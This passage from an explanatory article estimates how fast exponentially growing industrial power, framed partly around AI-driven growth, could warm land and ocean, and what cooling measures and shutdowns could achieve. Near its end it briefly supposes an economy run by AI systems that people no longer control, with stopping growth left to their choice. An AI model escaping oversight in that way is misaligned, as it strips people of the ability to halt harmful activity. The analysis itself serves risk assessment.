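| Uranium in ore, today's reactors | 8.6 × 10²¹ J | 0.002 K | 3.4 years |
| Uranium in ore, breeder reactors | 4.3 × 10²³ J | 0.08 K | 9 years |
| Uranium in seawater, today's reactors | 2.7 × 10²⁴ J | 0.5 K | 12 years |
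| Uranium in seawater, breeder reactors | 1.3 × 10²⁶ J | 24 K | 17 years |
| Deuterium in seawater | 1.6 × 10³¹ J | Enough to boil it 4,400 times | 34 years |

*Each fuel is assumed to supply all world power by itself, starting from 20 TW.*

The uranium figures follow from the IPCC's estimate that 7.1 million tonnes of ore-grade uranium hold 4,200 EJ. Undiscovered deposits might hold another 4,400 EJ. Today's reactors split less than 1% of the uranium atoms they use. A breeder reactor converts much of the rest into plutonium, which it can also split, and could yield 50 or more times as much energy from the same uranium. A few breeders already produce electricity, but reprocessing their fuel costs more than buying new uranium at present prices.

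With breeder reactors, the 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium in seawater could warm the whole ocean by 24 K. Splitting every uranium atom would warm it by about 70 K, which is still less than the 96 K needed to bring it to 100 °C.

Nobody extracts this uranium commercially. Seawater contains only about three parts per billion, and *Absorbents for Uranium Extraction From Seawater* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues) describes the low concentration and competing dissolved substances as major obstacles to profitable extraction. Research still focuses on finding better absorbent materials. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *New, efficient way to extract uranium from seawater reported* (2025) describes one developed at two Chinese universities. Leipzig University's *Energy Fundamentals* concludes that recovering uranium from the sea makes no economic sense and considers breeder reactors more likely.

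The volume of water is another obstacle. Breeders running at 6,000 TW would use about 200 kilograms of uranium a second. Even if the absorbent captured all the uranium in the water, about 60 million cubic metres of seawater would have to pass through it each second, roughly 50 times the flow of all the world's rivers.

Ordinary rock within 1.6 kilometres of the surface contains 25 trillion tonnes of uranium, according to the IPCC, over 5,000 times as much as the sea. Breeder reactors would get about 80 billion joules from a tonne of average rock, roughly three times the energy in a tonne of coal. All 25 trillion tonnes of uranium would yield enough energy to boil the ocean about 200 times. But average rock contains only 2.8 parts of uranium per million, and mines today need ore with at least 100 parts per million.

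Deuterium is the only fuel in seawater that could boil the ocean. About 156 of every million hydrogen atoms in the sea are deuterium, which amounts to 4.6 × 10¹⁶ kilograms. Fusing it completely, including the intermediate products, would release about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram. At today's rate of energy use, the supply would last 25 billion years, several times longer than the Sun will keep shining in its present form.

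No fusion plant has yet produced net electricity. As of 2025, only the National Ignition Facility in the United States had released more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to the fuel, and the lasers used much more energy than the fusion released. Most planned fusion plants would fuse deuterium with tritium, another form of hydrogen, and would have to make the tritium from lithium. Fusing deuterium alone requires much higher temperatures. The fuels that industry can use today would therefore warm the whole ocean by a small fraction of a kelvin.

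### Power from space

Solar panels or mirrors in orbit could collect sunlight that would otherwise miss Earth. If they beamed the energy down, all of it would be new heat, including the part lost at the receiving station. Beaming down 6,000 TW would add at least a third more heat than generating the same amount with panels on average land. Balbi and Lingam treat light redirected from space as an outside heat source, like nuclear or fossil fuel.

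Industry that collects and uses its power in orbit avoids most of this problem. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) proposes moving energy-intensive work such as AI data centres into space, where radiators could release their waste heat directly. Earth fills almost a third of the sky in low orbit, so the radiators would have to face away from it. Earth would then receive little more than the energy of the data beam. Factories that sent goods down might save little or no heat. Each kilogram in low orbit must lose about 33 million joules on the way down, nearly all of which becomes heat in the atmosphere. By comparison, making a kilogram on the ground takes about 13 million joules for steel and 76 million for aluminium, according to Binder's figures.

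### What happens when growth stops

At constant power, the mixed layer warms at a steady rate until it starts to lose much heat:

warming rate = heat added per year ÷ heat capacity

Solar panels covering all land would add about 4,500 TW of heat, or 1.4 × 10²³ joules a year. At a heat capacity of 1.0 × 10²³ joules per kelvin, this would cause 1.4 K of warming a year. Warming of 1 K would therefore take just over eight months, compared with 160 years at today's power.

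| Constant new heat | Mixed layer warms by 1 K | Whole ocean warms by 1 K | Surface warming after 1 year | Surface warming after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 TW | 3.2 years | 174 years | 0.2 K | 1.0 K |
| 4,500 TW, panels on all land | 8 months | 39 years | 1.1 K | 4.4 K |
| 6,000 TW from fuel or space | 6 months | 29 years | 1.4 K | 6.0 K |
| 21,000 TW | 55 days | 8 years | 5.0 K | 21 K |

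*The times assume no heat loss. The surface warming comes from the two-layer model, with a feedback parameter of 1.1 W/m² per kelvin, and excludes warming during the growth before it.*

Warming slows because the surface radiates more heat as its temperature rises. With panels on all land, the model gives 3.4 K of warming after five years and another 1 K over the next five. The surface would eventually warm by about 8 K, though most of the last few degrees would take centuries, as the deep ocean warmed. With 6,000 TW from fuel, the surface would eventually warm by about 11 K. Both increases are well below the runaway limit, so the ocean would remain liquid, but both exceed the 6 K of rapid warming that some ecological models associate with a collapse of global biodiversity.

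Stopping growth at a ceiling therefore limits how hot Earth gets but provides little time. If industrial power doubled every ten days, it would grow from today's level to 6,000 TW in 82 days. The surface would barely have warmed by then, but within a year it would have warmed by more than it has since the industrial revolution if the power came from fuel, and by only slightly less if it came from panels.

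### Could 16 kilograms of nanotechnology per person melt the ice caps?

In an online forum discussion about whether advanced AI might boil the oceans, one participant claimed that a small mass of nanotechnology could melt the polar ice caps. Nanotechnology here means machines built at molecular scale. The comment gives them a power density of 10 kilowatts per kilogram and allows 16 kilograms for each of 10 billion people. The total is

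16 kg × 10 billion × 10,000 W/kg = 1,600 TW.

This is 80 times present power use, which would take 6.3 doublings to reach. The machines would weigh 160 million tonnes, less than a tenth of the world's annual steel output, so their mass is no obstacle if such machines are possible. Supplying them with energy would be much harder, because Binder's solar film would have to cover 40 million square kilometres, more than a quarter of all land.

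If all 1,600 TW were new heat, it would add 3.1 W/m², about as much as the net forcing from human activity since 1750. The surface would eventually warm by nearly 3 K, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases. That would probably be enough to melt Greenland's ice sheet in time, though perhaps not all of Antarctica's, so the claim about the power is at least partly right.

It leaves out how long the melting would take. Melting both ice sheets requires 9.2 × 10²⁴ joules. At 1,600 TW, industry would release that much heat in about 180 years, but the ice would melt that fast only if all the heat went into it. Most would warm the ocean or escape to space. Ice has taken up about 3% of the excess heat in recent decades, and at that share the melting would take about 6,000 years. The share could rise as more icebergs broke off and melted in the sea, but it would still be far below 100%.

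According to the same comment, boiling the oceans would take only "a couple more orders of magnitude". A hundred times more power would be 160,000 TW, nearly eight times the runaway limit, so it would be more than enough. Evaporating all the water at that power would still take at least 700 years.

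## What overheats before the ocean does?

Land would overheat before the sea, and industrial regions before most other land. If industry released all its heat on land and its power use doubled every month, land could warm by an average of 6 K while the sea surface warmed by about 0.2 K.

The earlier sections used a single global surface temperature. Most of the planet's surface is ocean, so the average can stay low while land becomes dangerously hot.

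### Land and sea warm at different rates

*A Land-Sea Contrast Pattern in Surface Temperature and Atmospheric Circulation Trends* (Johnson and Rugenstein, 2026) finds that, outside the areas nearest the poles, land warmed by 1.58 °C between 1979 and 2025 and the ocean by 0.67 °C, a ratio of 2.37. The 43 climate models it examines give an average ratio of 1.78, and even the highest, 2.23, is below the measured value.

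Land warms most relative to the ocean soon after heating begins. In simulations that suddenly quadruple carbon dioxide, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming averages 2.44 over the first two years, then falls as the ocean catches up. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, gives an expected ratio of about 1.2 to 1.6 for the last 50 years of such a simulation. When power doubles quickly, most of the heat is always recent, so the early ratio is the better guide. That ratio is probably still too low for waste heat, because carbon dioxide heats both land and sea, while industry would release most of its heat on land.

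Some of the contrast would remain even after the sea had finished warming. Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2026), in *Radiative and dynamical controls on the land-ocean warming contrast in climate models*, explain this with the energy that air holds as heat and as water vapour. Winds tend to even out the total between land and sea. Over the sea, much of any increase goes into extra vapour. Air over land is drier, so more of the increase raises its temperature. If winds evened out the total completely, the ratio would be

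land warming ÷ sea warming = 1 + (L/c) × α × (1 − γ) × q.

Here L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (2.5 million joules) and c is the specific heat of air (1,005 joules per kilogram per kelvin). The air's capacity for vapour grows by a fraction α, about 7%, for each kelvin of warming. Sea air holds q, about 0.009 kilograms of vapour per kilogram of air, and air over land holds a fraction γ, about 0.7, of that amount. The result is about 1.46.

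### How far land warms by itself

Giani and colleagues estimate that if the sea stayed at a fixed temperature while industry heated the land, the atmosphere would carry about 80% of the added heat to the ocean, and land would radiate the rest to space. With a feedback parameter of 1.1 W/m² per kelvin over land, land would lose 5.5 W/m² in total for each kelvin it warmed, so each extra W/m² would warm it by about 0.18 K.

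Spread evenly over all land, 1,000 TW of waste heat is 6.7 W/m², enough to warm the land by 1.2 K. It takes about 12 million joules per square metre to warm the air above the land and the top metre or so of soil by 1 K. Dividing this by 5.5 W/m² per kelvin gives an e-folding time of about 25 days, so land would reach most of this warming within two or three months.

Meanwhile, the sea would warm slowly, and by the same reasoning each kelvin of that warming would add about 1.2 K on land. Combining these estimates with the two-layer ocean model gives the following times.

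| Doubling time | Land warms by 1 K | Sea warms by 1 K | Sea warming when land has warmed by 6 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 130 years | 166 years | 2.6 K |
| 1 year | 5.1 years | 7.5 years | 1.1 K |
| 1 month | 5.9 months | 10.6 months | 0.2 K |
| 10 days | 68 days | 122 days | 0.1 K |

*Starting from 20 TW, with all power counted as new heat and spread evenly over land. The two-layer model's surface temperature stands in for the sea's.*

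Stopping growth at the land-solar ceiling would not prevent this. If power doubled every ten days up to 6,000 TW and all of it was new heat, land would have warmed by nearly 3 K when growth stopped, and the warming would approach 7 K within about three months. If panels covering all land supplied the power, they would add only 4,500 TW of heat, and land would warm by 5 to 6 K. The previous section's figure of barely any warming at the end of such growth is for the whole globe, treated as a surface that warms as slowly as the sea.

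These figures are rough. The 80% share comes from a simplified model of the response to carbon dioxide, and industry would not spread its heat evenly. Detailed simulations of waste heat generally give more warming per W/m² over industrial regions than this estimate does.

### Simulations of waste heat

Warren Washington ran some of the first global simulations of waste heat in the early 1970s and couldn't separate its effect from the model's natural variability. The most cited later study, *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009), came from Mark Flanner, then at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. It distributed each country's energy use by population density, added simple daily and yearly cycles, and released all the heat into the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere.

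Flanner tested the waste heat of 2005 and projections for 2040 and 2100. The global averages were 0.03, 0.06 and 0.19 W/m², a growth rate of about 2% a year. Only the 2100 run warmed whole continental regions, by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. In the 2005 run, significant warming appeared only in grid cells that received more than 3 W/m².

Heating of 0.19 W/m² across Earth's surface is about 97 TW, which is 2.3 doublings from today's 20 TW. If power doubled every ten days, industry would reach that level in 23 days.

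Waste heat is distributed very unevenly around the world. UCAR's data page *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives 2005 averages of 0.39 W/m² for the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² for western Europe. In such regions, waste heat amounts to as much as 40% of the local forcing from carbon dioxide, compared with about 1% of greenhouse forcing worldwide.

Flanner compared a single run with waste heat to a single run without it, so chance differences in weather could affect the results. *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming over northern Asia* (Zhang, Cai and Hu, 2013) reduced this problem with five 100-year runs. The runs held sea temperatures to their normal seasonal cycle and added heat only in the 86 grid cells where energy use exceeded 0.4 W/m². Those cells released 6.7 TW, or 42% of world energy use at the time.

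The global average warmed by less than 0.01 K, but winter temperatures changed by up to 1 K in places far from the heat. Northern Asia and the Canadian Prairies warmed, while western Europe cooled. The heating had shifted the winds, which carried warm air into some regions and cold air into others. An experiment by Johnson and Rugenstein makes such an effect plausible. They warmed land by changing its reflectivity while holding sea temperatures fixed. The warming lowered air pressure over land, raised it over the sea and changed the winds.

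The size of the remote effect is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues used only one model and warn that others might behave differently. They give the global average of the added heat as 0.05 W/m², but 6.7 TW spread over Earth is only 0.013 W/m². If they used the larger figure in the model, they added almost four times too much heat. *Anthropogenic heat release* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2014) reports an even larger effect of 1 to 2 K in high northern latitudes, but it relies on a single pair of runs.

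*Anthropogenic heat release due to energy consumption* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines European summers in five simulations of 1992–2013 that include waste heat and again prescribe sea temperatures. Summers were 0.26 °C warmer on average than in a run without waste heat, and over 0.6 °C warmer in parts of central and eastern Europe. The share of summer days averaging above 25 °C rose from 4.0% to 5.3% in the areas with significant warming. Heatwaves did not change significantly across Europe, though some areas had one or two more heatwave days a year.

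Europe's waste heat was then a little under 0.3 W/m², so the region warmed by roughly 1 K per W/m², over five times the estimate for all land. In the simulation, the warmer ground reduced low cloud, which let in more sunlight. This could happen in reality, but the five heated runs share one 22-year comparison run, so unusual weather in that run would affect every result.

### Why cities are not already much hotter

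Cities already release far more heat per square metre than any of these regional averages. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (Li, Varquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that neighbourhoods release a few W/m² in suburbs and several hundred in dense centres. Zhang and colleagues cite 1,590 W/m² for central Tokyo on winter mornings.

Li and colleagues recount a calculation for London from 1878. London then released about 12 W/m² of heat, enough to warm the lowest 30 metres of air by 1.2 K an hour. If none of that heat had escaped, the city would have been about 30 K hotter than the countryside after a day. In practice, wind and rising air carry most of it away.

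In Tokyo and Osaka, waste heat in commercial districts fell by about half at weekends but hardly changed in nearby residential districts. Comparing afternoon temperatures in the two kinds of district gave about 0.01 K of warming per W/m² of waste heat. Li and colleagues found a similar value across 42 modelling studies, with a median of 0.017. Warming is stronger at night, when the air mixes less, at 0.04 K per W/m² in summer and 0.063 in winter.

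| Area heated | Warming for each added W/m² |
|---|---|
| City | About 0.01 K |
| All land, sea temperature fixed | 0.18 K |
| Whole planet, after the sea has warmed | 0.9 K |

A city stays fairly cool because it loses heat to cooler surroundings. As industry covered more land, the air blowing in would already be warm, so each W/m² would raise the temperature more. Today's urban measurements therefore can't show how hot a continent full of factories would become.

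Air conditioning makes outdoor heat somewhat worse. As a city warms, people use more power for cooling, and air conditioners release that power outdoors as heat, along with the heat they remove from buildings. Estimates for Osaka in Li and colleagues' review imply that this adds about 10% to the original warming in commercial districts and 25% in residential ones.

### Hot water near the coast

Power plants on the coast can release heat into seawater instead of air. A typical nuclear plant has to get rid of about 2 gigawatts of heat for each gigawatt of electricity it generates. If the cooling water is allowed to warm by up to 10 K, removing those 2 gigawatts takes about 49 cubic metres of seawater a second.

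That water first enters the sea near the plant, where warming depends on how quickly currents replace the water:

local warming = heat released per second × replacement time ÷ heat capacity of the local water

Warming a bay of 100 square kilometres that is 10 metres deep by 1 K takes 4.1 × 10¹⁵ joules. If currents replace the water every ten days, one such plant warms the bay by about 0.4 K. After four doublings, sixteen plants would warm it by almost 7 K. Heat loss to the air might roughly halve both figures, but slower currents would raise them.

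The heat capacity of the whole ocean doesn't appear in this formula. Even a very large ocean does little to limit warming in the bay if currents take weeks to carry the warm water out. The warm water also floats, so much of the heat stays near the surface.

An industry that discharged 1,000 TW of heat into water, warming it by 10 K, would need about 24 million cubic metres of water a second, roughly 20 times the flow of all the world's rivers. Plants farther out to sea could draw on more water, but operators would have to move either the industry or its heat offshore.

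### What people and other life can survive

How much heat people can survive depends on humidity as well as temperature. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, measures how far evaporation can cool something. In 2010, Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued that people could not survive long at a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C, because sweating could no longer remove the body's own heat. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University later tested young, healthy adults and found that in humid air their bodies began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C. Older people and those doing hard physical work probably have lower limits.

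Balbi and Lingam cite Sherwood and Huber's estimate that 12 K of global warming would make large areas uninhabitable for people and most other mammals. They also cite a 2021 study that found heat stress across many species above 10 K of warming.

Those estimates assume that the sea has warmed too. Most of the moisture in land air comes from the sea, so if land warmed quickly while the sea stayed cool, the relative humidity over land would fall. Warming air from 30 °C to 36 °C without adding moisture raises its wet-bulb temperature by only about 1.6 K, from 24 °C. People could therefore survive more land warming than the 12 K estimate suggests, at least while they had enough water to sweat. Dry heat would still harm crops, dry out soil and increase the risk of fire. Industry could also remove much of the protection that dry air provides by using cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating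 water into the air.

Ecosystems might fail earlier. The 6 K threshold for a collapse of biodiversity comes from models by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw (2018), which include how species depend on each other. An animal that tolerates the heat can still die out if its food disappears. Balbi and Lingam compare this with the fossil record, in which a couple of mass extinctions coincided with temperature changes of around 10 K. Those changes took far longer than a few months, so species would have less time to move or adapt in an industrial explosion. But the 6 K figure is a model result, and nobody has observed such a collapse.

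Fast growth would concentrate heat in the ocean's mixed layer, where most marine plants and algae live. Corals can bleach during a single warm season. Water also holds about 2% less oxygen for each kelvin of warming, while most fish and other cold-blooded animals need more oxygen as they warm. Warming of 6 K would therefore reduce the oxygen that surface water can hold by roughly a tenth.

With less mixing between the warm surface and the colder water below, less oxygen would reach the depths, and fewer nutrients would return to the surface to feed algae. The deep sea would probably take decades or longer to lose much of its oxygen, so if power doubled within months, surface life would suffer first.

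The moist greenhouse, in which Earth slowly loses its water to space, would begin much later, at about 42 K of warming, though published estimates vary by about 10 K either way. By then the heat would have killed most complex life on land, so this threshold matters mainly for whether Earth could recover.

### The time between thresholds

If warming is proportional to power use, it doubles whenever power does. The number of doublings between two levels of warming is then

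log₂(higher warming ÷ lower warming).

Going from 1 K to 6 K takes log₂(6), or about 2.6 doublings, and going from 1 K to 12 K takes about 3.6.

| Warming from 1 K to | Doublings | 30-year doubling | 1-year doubling | 1-month doubling | 10-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 2.6 | 78 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 months | 26 days |
| 12 K | 3.6 | 108 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 months | 36 days |
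| 42 K | 5.4 | 162 years | 5.4 years | 5.4 months | 54 days |

With monthly doubling, warming would go from barely dangerous to making large areas uninhabitable in less than four months. The exact thresholds hardly affect the timing. If ecosystems collapsed at 3 K instead of 6 K, the collapse would come one doubling earlier, and using 10 K instead of 12 K for heat stress changes the date by only about a quarter of a doubling. Existing greenhouse warming also reduces the remaining margin for any threshold measured from preindustrial temperatures.

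The linear assumption is reasonable for small amounts of warming. Balbi and Lingam's equilibrium formula is nearly linear at first, and even at 42 K of warming its curvature would add only 0.3 doublings. Changes in cloud or ice could cause larger departures from linearity in either direction. The assumption fails near the runaway greenhouse limit.

Power also has to keep growing for land to warm by 12 K before the sea warms much. With monthly doubling, land would warm by 1 K at about 1,200 TW and by 12 K at about 15,000 TW, which is more than twice what solar panels on all land could supply. If fuel or space power reached 6,000 TW and growth then stopped, land would still pass 6 K within a few months. It would reach 12 K only after the sea had warmed by several kelvin, which would take roughly four or five years.

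## Could the heat be moved or the growth stopped in time?

Moving or reflecting heat could postpone dangerous warming by a few doublings of power, but continued growth would soon cancel the gain. People could probably stop the growth in time if power doubled every year. If it doubled every month, they would have to agree on a limit before the growth began.

Reducing the heat that reaches the surface layer by a constant factor delays warming by the same number of doublings of power at any growth rate. Each tenfold reduction delays it by 3.3 doublings, which is 3.3 years if power doubles every year and 33 days if it doubles every ten days. Reflecting a fixed amount of sunlight delays warming less when growth is faster, because waste heat exceeds the reflected amount sooner.

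| Measure | Extra doublings, 1-year doubling | Extra doublings, 1-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Pipes pumping 16 million m³ of deep water a second | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Waste heat spread evenly through the whole ocean | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Reflecting 1.3% of absorbed sunlight | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Reflecting 10% of absorbed sunlight | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Reflecting all absorbed sunlight | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Radiating heat at 1,000 K, if 90% escapes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
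| 90% of industry in space | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% of industry in space | 6.6 | 6.6 |

*Extra doublings before the mixed layer warms by 1 K, starting from 20 TW, with no other heat lost to space.*

### Pumping heat into the deep ocean

The whole ocean has 55 times the heat capacity of the mixed layer, and 55 is about 2^5.8. Perfect mixing would therefore buy 5.8 doublings at most. To achieve that, pumps would have to carry heat down as fast as industry released it. The flow they would need is

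flow = power ÷ (heat capacity of a cubic metre × temperature rise).

With monthly doubling, industry would be using about 27,000 TW, or 27 petawatts (PW), when the mixed layer had warmed by 1 K. If each cubic metre of deep water warmed by 10 K as it took up the heat, the flow would be

2.7 × 10¹⁶ W ÷ (4.1 × 10⁶ J/m³ per K × 10 K) ≈ 660 million m³ per second.

The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north and returns cold water at depth, moves about 17 million cubic metres a second. The pumps would have to move almost 40 times as much, and twice that a month later. If power doubled yearly instead, it would be about 2,200 TW when warming reached one kelvin, and the pumps would have to move about three times as much water as the Atlantic circulation.

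The energy needed for pumping is a smaller problem. Warm water is less dense than cold, so pushing it down takes energy, but for a depth of one kilometre this is less than 0.1% of the heat the water carries, ignoring friction in the pipes. Once released, the water would tend to rise again unless the pumps mixed it with a much larger volume of cold water.

Climate researchers have simulated smaller versions of this, mainly to see whether pumps could counter greenhouse warming. Jürchott (2024), in *Examine and quantifying the potential of artificial upwelling*, modelled 500-metre pipes across 283 million square kilometres of ocean. The pipes raised 16.4 million cubic metres of water a second from 2025 to 2100, a rate based on an assessment of the most that present technology could achieve. Surface air cooled by 0.2 °C. Even if all the cooling came at once, it would delay the first kelvin of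 waste-heat warming by only about a quarter of a doubling time, or eight days if power doubled monthly.

The cooling came mostly from moving heat. When the simulated pipes brought up nutrients but left the water's temperature unchanged, the surface did not cool significantly. In *Direct cooling effect of artificial upwelling dominates*, Jürchott, Oschlies and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with low, medium and high carbon emissions. They found 0.17 to 0.27 °C of cooling by 2100, and lower carbon dioxide accounted for at most 27% of it.

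While the pumps ran, the ocean took up an extra 0.3 W/m², or about 150 TW. A cooler surface radiates less to space, so pumping makes the planet gain heat faster. Oschlies, Pahlow and colleagues (2010), in *Climate engineering by artificial ocean upwelling*, found that when the pumps stopped, surface temperature rose quickly and for decades to centuries stayed somewhat higher than if nobody had pumped. IFM-GEOMAR's *CO2 Reduction by artificial ocean upwelling?* (2010) includes a map of the extra warming in 2100 after pumping from 2011 to 2060. Oschlies concluded that operators could never turn the pumps off.

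Stronger ocean mixing can eventually warm the planet even if the mixing never stops. Kwiatkowski, Ricke and Caldeira (2015), in *Atmospheric consequences of disruption of the ocean thermocline*, greatly increased vertical mixing in the upper ocean of a climate model. The surface cooled at first, but warming began after about 50 years, and after 60 years the planet was up to 1.2 °C warmer than without the added mixing. The simulations were heading for 8.6 to 8.8 °C of extra warming. The team had expected centuries of cooling, according to Carnegie Science, where they worked.

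The cause was a loss of cloud and sea ice, which made Earth reflect less sunlight. Cold water chilled the air above it, and the air sank and suppressed cloud, while warmer water from below melted the ice. The total forcing was 15.5 to 15.9 W/m², or about 8,000 TW. That is 400 times present power use and more than a third of the extra heat Earth could radiate without a runaway greenhouse. The simulation was deliberately extreme, and real pipes would disturb the ocean less. But using the whole ocean to absorb heat from fast-growing industry would also require extreme mixing.

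Pumped heat can also return to the surface elsewhere. *Environmental impacts from the widespread implementation of ocean thermal energy conversion* reviews models of power plants that run on the temperature difference between warm surface water and cold deep water. It reports that simple models of a single water column show cooling above and warming below, but that in a three-dimensional model, warming at higher latitudes balanced the cooling of the tropics.

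### Reflecting sunlight

Reflecting a watt of sunlight that Earth would have absorbed cancels a watt of waste heat. Most proposals involve spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, based on the cooling that followed the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Cancelling all the net forcing from human activity since 1750 would require reflecting 3.1 W/m², or 1.3% of absorbed sunlight. The same reflection would cancel about 1,600 TW of waste heat.

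Reflecting sunlight could offset the waste heat of an industry that had stopped growing. Solar panels on all land would add about 4,500 TW of heat. Reflecting 3.7% of the sunlight Earth absorbs would cancel that, though the panels would lose a little power. If power use kept doubling, the amount of sunlight reflected would have to double with it. After 12.6 doublings from today's power use, waste heat would equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs, leaving no more to reflect.

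By then the surface would be dark, and plants would die even though the average temperature had not changed. Darkness also would not remove the limit on escaping infrared. Without sunlight, Earth could shed 282 W/m² of waste heat, or 144,000 TW, before a runaway greenhouse began, compared with about 21,000 TW under normal sunlight. Blocking all sunlight would therefore postpone the runaway by only 2.7 doublings of industrial power.

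Reflectors also have to keep working. *Response of the Indian summer monsoon to global warming, solar geoengineering and its termination* describes rapid warming as seemingly inevitable if large-scale reflection ends suddenly. If reflectors failed while offsetting 12,200 TW of waste heat, the mixed layer would start warming by almost 4 K a year.

### Radiating heat from hot surfaces

A very hot surface sheds heat quickly. At 1,000 K it emits 57,000 W/m², so radiating 27,000 TW would need only 480,000 square kilometres of radiators, or 0.3% of Earth's land. Some of their infrared would also be at wavelengths that pass through clear air more easily than the infrared from ordinary ground.

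But most waste heat is lukewarm, and raising its temperature takes work that becomes heat as well. For a perfect heat pump,

heat given off = heat removed × hot temperature ÷ cold temperature.

Moving one joule from 300 K to 1,000 K therefore produces 3.3 joules at the radiator. The pump reduces the heat left on Earth only if more than 70% of the radiation escapes to space. If 90% escapes, a third of the original heat remains, which allows 1.6 more doublings. Water vapour absorbs much of the infrared and thick cloud stops nearly all of it, so even 70% would be difficult to achieve.

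Power plants could release their heat at a high temperature without a heat pump, but they would then generate less electricity. An ideal engine supplied with heat at 1,500 K turns 80% of that heat into electricity if it releases the rest at 300 K, but only 33% if it releases the rest at 1,000 K. Factories would still turn the electricity into lukewarm heat. Even if all the heat released at 1,000 K escaped to space, the heat left on Earth for each unit of electricity would fall by only a fifth, which would allow 0.3 more doublings of electricity use.

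### Moving industry off Earth

Industry that collects its energy in space and uses it there adds almost nothing to Earth's heat. If only part of industry stays on Earth, the gain is

extra doublings = log₂(1 ÷ share left on Earth).

Moving most industry off Earth only delays the heating if the part that remains keeps growing. If 1% stays and its power doubles every month, it will produce as much heat as all of industry did before the move in less than seven months. The move is a permanent solution only if industry on Earth stops growing, however fast it grows elsewhere.

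Launching machinery into space would release relatively little heat. A large methane-fuelled rocket burns roughly 10 kilograms of methane for each kilogram it puts into orbit, which releases about 500 million joules. Launching a billion tonnes of machinery would release 5 × 10²⁰ joules, about as much energy as the world uses in ten months, and would warm the mixed layer by 0.005 K. If machines could then build more machines from material on the Moon or asteroids, most of the later growth would need no launches from Earth.

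Distance could be a greater obstacle than heat. A spacecraft can reach the Moon in about three days, but a trip to an asteroid often takes a year or more. If industry on Earth doubled every month, it would double at least 12 times during such a trip. The machines would therefore have to leave for an asteroid early or start on the Moon, and nobody has yet built a factory in either place.

### Warming still to come

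When power grows quickly, the surface has warmed far less at any moment than the current power would eventually warm it. In the two-layer ocean model used earlier, surface warming reaches 1 K when power reaches 3,500 TW with yearly doubling, or 32,000 TW with monthly doubling. If power then stayed at that level, the surface would eventually warm by 6.3 K in total in the yearly case. In the monthly case, the linear model gives 57 K.

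32,000 TW exceeds the threshold for a runaway greenhouse, so the surface would keep heating beyond the model's range, and 57 K is not a realistic final temperature. For an industry growing that fast, holding power constant after the first kelvin of warming would be too late, but switching it off would still work.

| Action when the surface has warmed by 1 K | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
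|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly doubling, power frozen | 1.6 K | 3.0 K | 3.6 K | 6.3 K |
| Monthly doubling, power frozen | 8.4 K | 25 K | 32 K | Runaway greenhouse |
| Either, power switched off | 0.8 K | 0.3 K | 0.1 K | Close to 0 K |

*Total surface warming from waste heat in the two-layer model, with a feedback parameter of 1.1 W/m² per kelvin.*

A fusion or nuclear plant stops adding heat almost as soon as it shuts down, whereas carbon dioxide goes on trapping heat long after a power plant closes. The ocean's surface layer then loses most of its extra warmth with an e-folding time of about four years, and land cools within months towards the temperature set by the sea.

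Industry could also cut power just enough to hold surface warming at 1 K. This would require a cut of 73% if power had been doubling yearly, or 97% if it had been doubling monthly, which would undo the last 1.9 or 5.1 doublings respectively. Power would then have to fall further as the deep ocean warmed and took up less heat.

Recovery is much slower after a long period of heating. If power stays constant until both layers have warmed fully, then stops, the surface loses about half its warming in roughly seven years, but 26% remains after a century. The model's deep layer cools with an e-folding time of about 210 years. The real ocean is deeper than the model's, so its deepest water would take longer to cool.

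That heat might return abruptly. A 2025 study by Ivy Frenger and colleagues, summarized by the US research programme Ocean Carbon & Biogeochemistry, simulated removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere over several centuries. After gradual cooling, warm water rose abruptly from the deep Southern Ocean and temporarily reheated the planet. The result comes from one model of intermediate complexity, but it is a reason to doubt that heat sent into the deep ocean would stay there for as long as needed.

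### Measuring response time in doublings

During two years of negotiation, power would double twice if its doubling time were one year, 24 times if it were one month and 73 times if it were ten days. Setting a deadline in years therefore requires knowing the growth rate.

Industrial power has to stop growing at 3,400 TW, 7.4 doublings from today, to keep eventual warming from waste heat below 6 K, the level linked earlier to a possible collapse of biodiversity.

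| Doubling time | Surface warming at 3,400 TW | Latest start for a two-year response |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 3.6 K | 220 years after growth begins |
| 1 year | 1.0 K | 5.4 years after growth begins |
| 1 month | 0.1 K | 17 months before growth begins |
| 10 days | 0.04 K | 22 months before growth begins |

If growth started in a sector as small as today's data centres, it would take about 16 doublings to reach 3,400 TW. With monthly doubling, a two-year response would still have to start eight months before the growth did. Governments could shorten the response by agreeing in advance on a level of power at which industry must stop, leaving only the shutdown to carry out. Power plants can stop within minutes or hours, so a shutdown can be quick, but it would be much harder if people depended on the same machines for food and medicine.

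Temperature would be a poor trigger for stopping growth. If power use doubled every month, it would be about 6,400 TW by the time the surface had warmed by 0.2 K, enough to stand out from ordinary yearly changes. That is already well past the limit in this example.

Power use itself is much easier to detect. Doubling today's supply with Binder's thin solar film, the fastest-growing energy source considered earlier, would take about 500,000 square kilometres of film, roughly the area of Spain. Satellites could detect that, and grid operators could measure large flows of electricity within seconds. World energy statistics, however, come out months after the end of the year they describe. If power doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold within that year and still be growing when the figures appeared.

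Detection helps only if someone can act on it. If AI systems that people no longer control ran the economy, the outcome would depend on whether those systems chose to stop the growth.

### Would a machine-run economy stop itself?

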